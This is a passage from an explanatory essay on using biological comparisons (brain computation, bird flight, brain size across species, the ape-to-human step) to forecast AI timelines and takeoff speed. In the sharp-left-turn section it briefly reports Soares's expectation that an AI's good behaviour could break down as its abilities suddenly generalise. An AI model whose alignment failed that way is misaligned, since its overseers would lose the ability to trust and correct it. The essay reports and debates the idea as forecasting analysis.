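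Forecasters also have to convert a ceiling in FLOP into a date. In the simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, the gap between required and affordable compute shrinks by about seven orders of magnitude from 2025 to 2045, or one every three years. At that pace, a ceiling six orders of magnitude too high gives a date about 18 years too late, and the error grows once spending growth slows. Such a ceiling is too imprecise to distinguish between 2035 and 2050, though it is still evidence against a forecast of AI in a thousand years.

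For the neural-network anchors to give a valid upper bound, methods like those of 2020 must also keep improving all the way to human level. Yudkowsky thought they probably would not. Karnofsky thought that something not far from GPT would probably work, given decades of refinement and enough computation. This is their main disagreement about the bound, and because it concerns machine learning, a better count of synapses would do almost nothing to settle it.

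### Is the history fair to Moravec?

Yudkowsky argues partly from history, saying that people keep making this kind of forecast and it keeps failing. Carl Shulman commented that the dialogue partly makes a straw man of Moravec. The imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second. Christiano quoted what seemed to be the source of that date, a passage about a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer with the same power by 2030. He read it as a forecast that AI would have its major effects sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Shulman added that Moravec had expected AI to need much more compute than one lifetime of learning, and to arrive around the time brain-like computing power became cheap enough for ordinary research.

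Yudkowsky answered that Moravec may have revised his argument by 1998, after a decade that made the original forecast look less likely. But Kokotajlo skimmed the 1988 book and found that Moravec was already forecasting human-equivalent power on a personal computer in about 40 years. Moravec seems to have held the longer forecast from the start, so this example is weaker evidence than the dialogue suggests.

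Shulman also defended the emphasis on hardware. He thought forecasters should give computation the most attention because the amount used in AI research had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few. Considering computation also helps rule out extremes. The total computation used by evolution is evidence against very high requirements, and he would give less credence to human-level AI running on less computation than an insect's brain. Kosoy objected that algorithms can keep improving even when the research workforce is steady, because the same number of people keep making new discoveries every year.

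Yudkowsky also cites a generalisation by the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050, which fits. Karnofsky replied that forecasts fit the generalisation only loosely, that his own median was 40 years away, and that people he knew had drawn medians of 15 years or less from Cotra's report. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts and found that, by this trend, a forecast made in 2020 would put strong AI more than 30 years away. When he left out every forecast of a date after 2100, the median was 25 years. Even a perfect match would be only a reason for suspicion, since a sound method could also produce an estimate of 30 years.

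### Bird muscle and aircraft engines

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, offers a successful case that helps show when a biological figure can carry over. He imagines someone in the late 1800s who predicts that people will fly soon after engines match bird muscle in power for their weight. A critic objects that birds flap, that nobody knows how they soar or keep their balance, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce them.

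The critic is wrong about the forecast, despite being right about birds. Kokotajlo's research assistant collected data on engines from the period. Their power-to-weight ratio rose until it reached that of bird muscle at around the time the Wright brothers flew, and the brothers' own engine had a ratio close to the bird's. Kokotajlo concludes that the aeroplane was invented in that decade because of progress in engines, though insight and experiment determined who invented it.

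Engineers could therefore have learned from birds roughly how much power for its weight a flying machine needed, but not how to steer one. Bird muscle was also no guide to fuel use, since aeroplanes work well with much poorer energy efficiency than birds. The power comparison has a physical basis because birds and aeroplanes both have to hold their weight up in the same air. No similar law is known to connect computation in brains and neural networks. The engine data are also incomplete, and most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive instead of the engine alone. Because engines were improving throughout the period, they could also have crossed a somewhat higher or lower threshold than the bird's near 1903.

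Kokotajlo's better argument is that evolution would have produced our intricate brain even if a simple network ten times its size, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even more difficult, and a longer childhood would give an animal more time to be eaten. Animals did better with small brains that used clever tricks and had some behaviour built in as instinct. Some of the brain's complexity may also keep animals interested in reproducing without making them more intelligent.

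If the brain would look much the same whether AI is easy or hard to build, its appearance is weak evidence either way. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI needs some secret ingredient, and that an intricate brain is certain if it does and 98 percent likely if it doesn't. Seeing that the brain is intricate should raise the forecaster's probability of a secret ingredient to only about 50.5 percent.

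Kokotajlo says such an objection must show that AI needs a particular property of the brain and that researchers won't find a way to supply it soon after networks become large enough. He constructs an example from data efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs. An AI that learns slowly could work in a call centre, but it might be useless for running a company because the world would change before it had learned the job. Larger networks learn from less data, but they may still need too much, and decades of work haven't solved the problem. He thinks this is a good argument but wasn't yet convinced, since someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly from birds' energy efficiency or control in flight.

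He calls flight weak evidence and would like a study of other inventions with an obvious counterpart in nature. Flight is also the example people remember, and nobody knows how typical it is. In his comparison, network size and training time correspond to engine power, but he deliberately leaves both terms vague. His forecast for AI doesn't yet have a measurable threshold like the one in the bird forecast.

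### Hanson's tested abstractions

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued in 2008 about when one case can be used to predict another, as part of a debate about how suddenly AI might transform the world. They later collected the posts in a book. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson objected to people calling his arguments analogies. He argued that every prediction ignores most details and keeps a few, and that it succeeds if those few are the important ones. For example, an economist can compare the growth rates of farming and industry even if their machines look nothing alike.

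Hanson wanted people to use abstractions that had already been tested on many other cases. His own came mostly from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had used them for decades. He thought that, in those terms, machine intelligence resembled the earlier arrivals of humans, farming and industry.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, answered that the choice of category is a large part of the problem. He argued that a forecaster should explain why AI belongs in a group with humans, farming and industry before putting it there. He preferred to compare processes by how well they search for solutions, which puts evolution and human engineering in very different classes. Hanson commented that everything is new to people at some point, and that they can only understand it through abstractions drawn from older things.

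Hanson and Yudkowsky each have a point. An abstraction that works on old cases may fail when the thing that produced them changes, as it might if machines did the research. But Yudkowsky's idea of search power had a far weaker record, and he had no standard measure of it that other people could check. By Hanson's standard, forecasters who use the biological anchors would need evidence that the brain's FLOP/s figure predicts something about machines other than the date in dispute. For example, they could estimate the computation in the brains of bees or mice before looking at how networks perform, then check whether networks matched the animals' abilities at about that amount.

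### Four errors in using biological numbers

A forecaster who chooses the matching quantity after the fact can nearly always find one that fits. In Yudkowsky's history, Moravec relies on the speed of one brain. Once that seems to have failed, a person on the internet switches to evolution's total computation, and Open Philanthropy later prefers the number of parameters and the examples needed to train them. There were reasons for these changes. Moravec, for instance, could hardly have included the computation used in training, because most AI programs at the time had no enormous training phase. But a reason found after a failure is weak support, and forecasters should have to use the new quantity to predict something they didn't already know. Kokotajlo's bird comparison does a little better on this test, because he guessed that power-to-weight was the key variable before he had the engine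 data, although he knew when the Wrights flew.

People also treat an upper bound as an estimate. The person on the internet concludes from evolution's 10⁴³ operations that AI isn't coming any time soon. But if that much computation is enough, it follows only that AI doesn't need more. Another character puts 10⁴³ in the middle of a range and assumes the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower, although engineers who can plan should need much less computation than a blind search. Karnofsky suspects that the real person behind this example may have meant the number as an upper bound.

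Averaging anchors can produce meaningless agreement. Cotra's lifetime anchor has a median of 10²⁸ FLOP and her evolution anchor 10⁴¹. Their midpoint in orders of magnitude is 10³⁴·⁵, almost exactly the median of her medium-horizon anchor. This match doesn't confirm that estimate, because the lifetime figure starts from a single childhood and the evolution figure from the whole history of animal life, and no method of building AI lies halfway between them. Cotra didn't average in this way. She weighted the anchors by probability, as rival answers to one question, which is a reasonable way to combine them, but the result is only as good as the adjustments that turn each biological total into an answer. Cannell complained that the model spreads probability over many poorly grounded anchors, and that most readers will look only at the combined median.

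That median is also the clearest case of too much precision. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*, a review of the dispute, repeats the model's figure of a 50 percent chance by 2052. Cotra rounded it to 2050, but even that is too exact, because superforecasters' inputs moved the date by about 40 years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky warns that a long report with many careful alternative calculations leads readers to trust its numbers more, even when it lists all the ways they could be wrong. Karnofsky's range of 25 to 75 percent by 2060 is much closer to the precision these inputs allow.

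## Brain size and ability across species

Researchers compare species to learn how ability changes as brains get larger, because a single figure for the human brain can't show this. Some forecasters have used the resulting graphs to try to learn how machines change as they get larger. Many of these graphs come from allometry, the study of how one bodily measure, such as brain mass, changes with another, such as body mass.

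### A straight line on logarithmic axes

Larger animals have larger brains, but brains grow more slowly than bodies. Across mammals the relation is roughly a power law:

brain mass = *a* × (body mass)^*b*

On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies a quantity by ten, a power law becomes a straight line with slope *b*. The best-known fit for mammals, by Harry Jerison, has a slope of two-thirds and an *a* of 0.12, with brain and body masses in grams. On this line, an animal 1,000 times heavier than another has a brain only 100 times heavier.

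Few species lie exactly on the line, and a species' vertical distance from it is called its residual. Jerison expressed the residual as an encephalization quotient (EQ), which is the actual brain mass divided by the mass the line predicts. For a 65-kilogram person, the line predicts 194 grams. A human brain weighs about 1,500 grams, so the EQ is about 7.7. For a five-tonne elephant, the line predicts about 3,500 grams and the brain weighs about 4,600, so the EQ is 1.3.

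EQ puts humans far ahead of every other species, which helped make it popular as a measure of intelligence. But it depends on the body as much as the brain. If a person gains 20 kilograms, their EQ drops from 7.7 to about 6.5, even though their brain hasn't changed. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) notes that capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than great apes, although the apes behave more flexibly, and that an elephant's EQ is about the same as a camel's or a squirrel's.

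### Counting neurons instead

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a faster way to count brain cells. They dissolve the tissue into a soup of cell nuclei, stain the ones from neurons, and count the nuclei in samples under a microscope. Herculano-Houzel and her co-authors used the method on the brain of one adult male African elephant, and Olkowicz and colleagues used it in 2016 on parrots and on songbirds, which include crows and ravens. In the table below, the second and third columns are based on typical body masses, and the last column gives the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex or, for the raven, in the pallium, the corresponding part of a bird's forebrain.

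| | Brain mass | Share of body mass | EQ on Jerison's line | All neurons | Cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 0.09% | 1.3 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1,500 g | 2.3% | 7.7 | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 400 g | 0.8% | 2.5 | 28 billion | 7.4 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2% | 1.0 | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

The chimpanzee's total neuron count is a secondhand estimate from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, and its cortical count is double the count for one hemisphere. The human numbers are uncertain too. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the total could be from 61 to 99 billion neurons, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

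The elephant ranks first by brain mass but last by brain mass as a share of body mass. Small animals tend to have a larger share because the slope of the line is less than one: a species a thousand times lighter than another should have a brain ten times larger relative to its body. The elephant also has the most neurons, but 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum. It has about 45 neurons there for each one in the cortex, compared with an average of about four in other mammals. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons are used for the trunk or for the very low sounds with which elephants communicate. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has a third as many neurons, because they are less densely packed. A milligram of its grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies, contains about 3,700 neurons, compared with about 21,000 in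 humans.

Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, according to *Bird brains*, and more of them are in the forebrain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* calculates from the 2016 counts that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals. Brain mass is therefore a poor measure for comparing species as different as ravens and elephants.

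Humans rank first again when only cortical neurons are counted, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues take the elephant as support for the view that this number explains human abilities. Before they counted the elephant's neurons, however, they had proposed that the best measure was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. The elephant has three times as many of these as humans, and they left the cerebellum out of their conclusion. They may have had good reasons, but if a measure is chosen because it ranks humans first, that ranking can't be evidence that the measure explains human abilities. Humans may not even rank first in cortical neurons, since Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, cite a count of about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the pilot whale, more than twice the human number.

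### Testing self-control in 36 species

Neuron counts are useful to forecasters only if they track what animals can do. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes a 2014 study in which Evan MacLean and colleagues gave 567 animals from 36 species two tasks where the obvious action is the wrong one. In the A-not-B task, an animal finds food in the same place several times, then watches it being moved to another place, and fails if it searches the old one. In the cylinder task, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and an animal that reaches straight for the food hits the wall and fails.

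Absolute brain volume predicted success better than anything else the researchers tested, and the size of a species' social groups was a poor predictor. Other studies support relative brain size instead. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review that calls the whole hypothesis "highly controversial", cites a comparison of 39 carnivore species in which brain size relative to the body predicted success at solving problems. The difference matters for AI because absolute brain size at least resembles the size of a model, while relative brain size has no equivalent in a model, which has no body.

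The link between brain size and score in MacLean's data also comes mostly from monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reports that the correlation was significant in that group (p < 0.01) but not in other mammals (p = 0.71). It also reports that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance on the A-not-B task. That comparison included 14 monkey and ape species but only three bird species, so it could easily have missed a real ability in birds.

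Several animals with small brains have since done well on tests of self-control. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds matched great apes at holding back a movement, even though a raven's brain weighs about a thirtieth of a chimpanzee's. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* extends the finding to a much smaller bird. *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* found that guppies, whose brains are less than a hundredth the size of the smallest in MacLean's sample, performed like mammals and birds.

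I would be cautious about concluding from these tests that self-control doesn't require a large brain. The tests require an animal to stop a reach, which is much easier than turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, the ability many researchers mean by self-control.

*Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks* found that dogs that do well on one test of inhibition don't reliably do well on another, so the tests may not measure a single ability. A test may also suit some bodies better than others, a possibility that Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) raised about parrots and the cylinder test in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*. The evidence for ravens' ability is stronger, because they also rival great apes on a broader set of physical and social problems in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive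 skills*.

### What a few dozen species can show

Species are not independent data points, because related species inherit traits from common ancestors. Suppose ten monkey species with large brains score 90 percent on a test and ten rodent species with small brains score 50. If each group inherited both its brain size and its score from one ancestor, the twenty species provide only one independent comparison. Statisticians correct for this by using the family tree to check whether scores changed along the same branches as brain size. MacLean and colleagues made such a correction, but it can't add information that their sample lacks, and 20 of the 32 species with results on the cylinder task are primates.

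It is also hard to separate brain size from the traits that go with it. Animals with large brains tend to grow up slowly and live long, and a sample of 32 species can't do much to show which of these traits matters. *The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task*, for example, relates the same cylinder scores to how long the young depend on their parents.

Studies within one species avoid most of the problem of ancestry. In 2005 Michael McDaniel combined 37 samples of people who had taken intelligence tests and had their brains scanned, and found a correlation of 0.33 between brain volume and test score. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies, with more than 8,000 people in total, and found a correlation of 0.24, which means that brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. They also found that researchers had often left weak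 results out of their publications.

These figures also show what goes wrong when someone extends a line beyond its data. Human brain volumes have a standard deviation of about 10 percent, so at a correlation of 0.24, a brain 10 percent larger is associated with about 3.6 more IQ points. A chimpanzee's brain is about 73 percent smaller than a human's. Extending the line that far gives the chimpanzee an IQ of 74, a low human score, which is absurd because a chimpanzee can't read the questions. A forecaster who extends a line from animals through humans to machines can't spot this kind of mistake, because there are no data beyond the last point to check the line against.

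### Sutskever's steeper line

At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, would end because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to learn from. He then showed a graph of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic axes. Most mammals follow one line, and the hominids, here meaning humans and their extinct relatives, follow a steeper one. In the partial transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, he calls this an example of "biology figuring out some kind of different scaling". According to Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, he concluded that AI might similarly need to find a new way to scale.

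A machine scaling law relates a model's error to its size or training compute. Sutskever's graph plots brain mass against body mass, neither of which measures performance. Brain mass is most like model size, which belongs on the horizontal axis of a scaling law, and body mass has no counterpart.

The steep hominid slope measures how much the brain grew relative to the body. An early hominid such as *Australopithecus* weighed perhaps 40 kilograms and had a brain of about 450 grams. From there to a 65-kilogram human, the body grew roughly 1.6-fold and the brain 3.3-fold, which gives a slope of about 2.5, compared with two-thirds on Jerison's line. The slope is steep partly because the body grew so little. If the body hadn't grown at all, the line would have been vertical, regardless of what the larger brain could do. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company that spends a growing share of its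 budget on computing. It can train larger models, but each extra FLOP adds no more ability than before.

The hominids on such a graph are also ancestors and close cousins of one another, so their line represents a single evolutionary episode, no matter how many fossils it includes. The graph is still a fair precedent because it shows that a pattern across many mammals can break in one lineage, and Sutskever attached no number or date to it. His talk included better evidence for another kind of scaling in OpenAI's o1, a model that uses more computation to work out an answer. Researchers can directly measure how o1's results improve as it uses more computation.

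### From brain size to automated work

In his 2023 model of AI progress, Tom Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it would take to get from AI that can do 20 percent of economic tasks to AI that can do all of them. His central estimate was four orders of magnitude. One of the seven considerations he drew on was how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

The horizontal axis here is easier to convert to training compute than the one in Sutskever's graph, but the conversion still requires an assumption. In Cotra's model, a tenfold larger brain requires about 63 times as much training compute. At that rate, four orders of magnitude of compute correspond to a 170-fold difference in brain size. A human cortex has only 2.2 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, which corresponds to about four times as much compute.

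Nobody knows how to convert animal ability into a share of economic tasks, and the answer depends on how one divides human work into tasks. Chimpanzees do almost none of the work that people are paid for. If that counts as zero percent of economic tasks, a fourfold increase in compute covers nearly the whole distance to full automation, and Davidson's gap is far too wide. If seeing, moving and remembering where things are count as a large part of most jobs, then much smaller brains already do some of the work, and the gap could be wider.

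Brain size also mixes the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithm, which effective compute is supposed to combine in a known way. A raven has about a sixth as many neurons in its pallium as a chimpanzee has in its cortex. By the same conversion, it should need about 26 times less compute, yet it does about as well on many tests. This gap between two brain designs is larger than the whole gap between chimpanzees and humans. Animal behaviour is only one of seven considerations in Davidson's estimate, so including it may do little harm, but it can't narrow the estimate much.

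### More neurons or a different plan

The case for building larger versions of existing AI models looks better if humans are cleverer simply because they have more of what other primates have than if evolution had to redesign the brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* supports the first view. The human brain has the mass, the volumes of grey and white matter, and the ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere that one would expect of a primate brain with that many neurons. Only its total number of neurons is unusual. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain, with about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's.

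Werbos and Wack sort mammals' brains into four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean, the group of whales and dolphins) and argue that lineages reached higher levels through changes in brain design, not by adding more of the same structures. In their account, the move from rodent to primate was a change of wiring. Primates have mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing, and they think these neurons let primates learn by watching. The redesign went further in whales, whose cortex lacks one of the usual layers.

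Werbos and Wack's best evidence for a human redesign comes from ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane that carry its electrical signals. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues measured them in 2021 in one type of cortical neuron from ten mammal species. In nine of these, larger neurons had more densely packed channels, so a given volume of cortex could carry the same total current across species. Human neurons had far fewer channels than this rule predicts. Werbos and Wack hypothesize that the energy saved supports more long-distance connections.

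The rest of the hierarchy is weaker. Werbos and Wack say rodents learn only from their own experience, but rats pick up food preferences from other rats, and mice can learn fear by watching another mouse receive a shock. They put whales on the top level, although they acknowledge that nobody has recorded activity in a whale's brain during complex behaviour. They also say they are ranking architectures, not cognition, in which case the levels can't show that a new architecture made any animal more intelligent.

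Some writers see the same communication problem in large brains and in AI. White matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain, grows faster than grey matter. Across 59 mammal species, ten times as much grey matter goes with about 17 times as much white matter. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation needed for those comparisons. But that increase comes from longer text, whereas white matter increases with the size of the brain. A developer can make a model ten times larger without lengthening the text.

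The two views conflict less than they seem to, because wiring can change predictably with brain size. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, found that white matter expands much faster in rodents than in primates as the cortex gains neurons. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compares 14 primate species across a 350-fold range of brain sizes and finds that larger brains have sparser long-range connections. Enlarging a primate brain would therefore also change how it is connected, which a neuron count wouldn't show.

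The ion channels are harder to fit into the scaled-up view, because human neurons don't follow a rule that holds in the other nine species. But those nine included macaques and marmosets, and no apes. The unusual neurons could have evolved before the human and chimpanzee lines separated, in which case they would not explain anything that people can do and chimpanzees can't.

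## The step from ape to human as evidence for sudden gains in AI

The step from ape to human was small by biological standards, whether evolution enlarged the primate brain or rewired it. A human brain weighs three to four times as much as a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated only about six million years ago. Yet eight billion humans have altered the land, the oceans and the climate, while a few hundred thousand chimpanzees survive in shrinking forests. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the forecast people usually draw from this contrast. If ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees could acquire language, science and control of the planet in so short a time, AI might also go from unimpressive to dominant in one leap.

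Six million years is a poor guide to the pace of AI, since engineers work much faster than evolution. But the ratio of input to outcome might carry over. In human evolution, a modestly larger brain went with an enormous gain in power. In Cotra's model, a brain 3.75 times larger needs about 11 times as much training compute. Developers have made increases of that size several times, and none of them changed the world as the arrival of humans did. The argument therefore works only if there is a threshold of scale that AI has yet to cross.

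### Yudkowsky on the returns to a better brain

Yudkowsky argued for sudden gains in AI in his 2008 debate with Hanson, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. He argued that natural selection pushes with roughly constant strength, yet it didn't take longer and longer to produce each further improvement in hominid brains. He added that hominids couldn't redesign their own brains, whereas an AI that could redesign itself would use each gain to make the next one faster.

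Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the growth of hominid brains as evidence that the returns on investment in thinking did not fall sharply anywhere between ape and human. Selection enlarges a brain only while the extra tissue adds more to an animal's number of surviving offspring than its energy use takes away. Hominid brains grew for about two million years, which suggests that extra brain tissue continued to be a net benefit.

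The inference is stronger if the returns to brain size are measured in offspring rather than in problems solved. If hominids competed mainly with one another, they may have needed bigger brains to keep up, as trees in a forest grow tall because their neighbours do. Brains would then have grown even if each extra gram added little to what a group could achieve. Better wiring could also have made extra tissue more valuable, so the returns to size alone may have been falling even as brains grew.

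Evidence on the returns to research gives less support to Yudkowsky's view. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same decline, because the easiest discoveries are made first, whoever does the research. But chips kept improving on schedule because companies spent enough on research to offset the decline. A fast-growing supply of AI researchers might also offset it in AI, at least for a while.

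Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave the argument a newer form in 2022 and called the event a "sharp left turn". Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes his main example, that humans reached the moon without evolution first having to weed out generations of bad rocket engineers. Abilities that evolved for other purposes also worked for rockets. Soares expects an AI to become general enough at some point to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most skilled feats. He also expects its good behaviour to break down at the same moment, but the leap in ability could happen without that breakdown.

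### Engelbart's team and Henrich's explorers

Hanson doubted that a small group, human or machine, could pull far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team worked on this idea for years, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

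Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own design. He thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. The mouse did not make Engelbart's brain better, whereas an AI's discoveries could improve the AI itself. Hanson answered that he saw no more of this cumulative advantage in AIs than in human teams with tools. Engelbart's failure is one case, and we can't infer from it what would happen if the tools did the thinking.

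Hanson also pointed out that not every great transition had a single winner. The form of life from which all living things descend seems to have eliminated every other. The pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller lead, which he attributed mainly to information leaking to competitors. AI companies hire one another's staff and study one another's products, so on this view they should stay fairly close even if the whole industry speeds up.

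Hanson credits humans' gains over apes mostly to culture, the skills and knowledge that people learn from one another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition of 1860 and 1861, whose leaders starved in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers had normal human brains and ate a local plant, but they didn't know how to prepare it safely. Henrich also cites tests in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration. The tests don't rule out a role for individual brainpower, because two-year-olds are a long way from adult ability.

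A simple model with invented figures shows how a small change in copying could have a large effect. In the model, each generation discovers ten useful techniques and keeps a fixed share of those it inherits.

| Share kept | Techniques in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 1,000 |

The last improvement is only nine percentage points, but it multiplies the stock by ten. Even so, at 99 percent a group that starts with nothing needs about 230 generations to get nine-tenths of the way to 1,000. Human power may therefore have required a modest change in the brain but come mostly from people's combined efforts much later.

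This weakens the case for a leap in AI, because a slightly cleverer machine would gain little from its own cleverness, and language models already learn from the written record of human culture. But culture could also speed AI up, because copies of a program can pass on what they learn almost perfectly and in seconds, which no human society can do.

### A trait that selection had neglected

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* offers a different explanation. Evolution selects for success in leaving descendants, which for a chimpanzee depends very little on designing technology or accumulating knowledge. Simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unselected for millions of years. Once conditions changed so that these abilities led to more descendants, selection produced the changes quickly. Richard Ngo calls this the changing selection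 pressures argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

Christiano supports it by comparing humans and chimpanzees at what chimpanzees evolved to do. Humans are clearly better overall, but the gap is much smaller, more like the one between chimpanzees and gibbons or between lemurs and squirrels. He also notes that evolution does not select traits for their future benefits. Passing on knowledge helps a whole group over many generations but does little for the individual who does it, so selection favours it only weakly.

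AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start and work to make them more useful. An AI at the chimpanzee stage should already be quite valuable, even though chimpanzees can't do office work. Christiano therefore expects many moderately useful systems, each a modest improvement on the last, before any very powerful one.

This explains the human leap without implying one for AI, but it holds only if developers don't neglect anything important. They aim at what they can measure and sell, and they can fail to think of a simple change. Thousands of well-funded researchers are much less likely than natural selection to miss such a change for long. But even if they missed it for only five years, finding it could still cause a jump, because by then they would have much larger machines to apply it to.

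### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans leapt ahead of other apes because they began to use culture to pass on a useful share of what they learned. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and evolution makes one small change to the genes before the next generation starts again.

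Pope estimates the effect with round numbers. If a brain updates twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in its culture, culture should advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least one generation of natural selection. Nobody has measured this, so the calculation illustrates a large gap but doesn't establish its size.

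Unlike evolution, AI developers put most of their compute into one large training run and keep the result. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from trial models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Developers start each new model from scratch, which resembles the death of a generation, but each model uses far more compute than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest. Saving everything the earlier models had learned would therefore help a little, but it couldn't free up a billion times more compute than developers already use.

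Pope concludes that forecasts of how suddenly AI will improve should not draw on evolution. He compares AI developers who worry about evolution's example to carmakers who worry because a rival's cars explode, when that rival uses landmines as hubcaps. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since nearly all of them differ from AI in some known way. Pope replied that he was rejecting two particular uses of evolution, first as evidence for a leap in AI and then, once that argument has failed, as a guide to other aspects of AI.

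Pope's reasoning follows Bartha's second test, which is whether the connection that held in the source can hold in the target. The test works only if Pope has identified the right connection. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* reports an objection from Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, that nobody agrees on which innovation let culture take off. It could have been symbolic language, more faithful imitation or a new kind of social structure. Many animals learn from their parents and neighbours, so evolution had already made some use of social learning. If the decisive step was a specific invention such as language, it could have come suddenly, and AI might develop an equivalent.

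Pope thinks rapid progress could still come from AIs that do AI research, or from AIs that seek out new data to teach themselves useful skills. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human transition, because neither would suddenly start a process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Mowshowitz sees AIs that train other AIs as rather like humans who train other humans through culture, so he thinks the mechanism behind the human transition may also operate in AI. A reader commenting on Pope's essay argued that brains learn from far less data than AI models do, so a much more efficient way to learn must exist, and a sudden switch to it would bring abrupt gains whatever caused the human leap.

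### Progress without a larger brain

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He compares the human genome to the code for a learning program, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. In this analogy, the last 100,000 years of human history look like one very long run of nearly unchanged code. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone outside giving them bigger brains or better data.

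Byrnes explains this with three abilities: people generate ideas and pass them on, select the ones that make sense, and build further ideas on those. He argues that Pope's account covers the first, which language models share with us, but leaves out the other two. Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, could also improve without human examples, because the rules of the game determined who had won. Proof-checking software can provide the same kind of feedback in mathematics. No such check exists for running a business or planning a war, where people rely on a general sense of whether an idea makes sense.

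In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models lacked the full set of abilities. A model could identify a mistake during a conversation, but this did not change its weights, so it could repeat the mistake in the next conversation. He expected this to change. He thinks AI will start to go beyond human knowledge on its own once a new training method supplies the missing abilities. He would bet that this shift will take longer than one training run, perhaps a couple of years.

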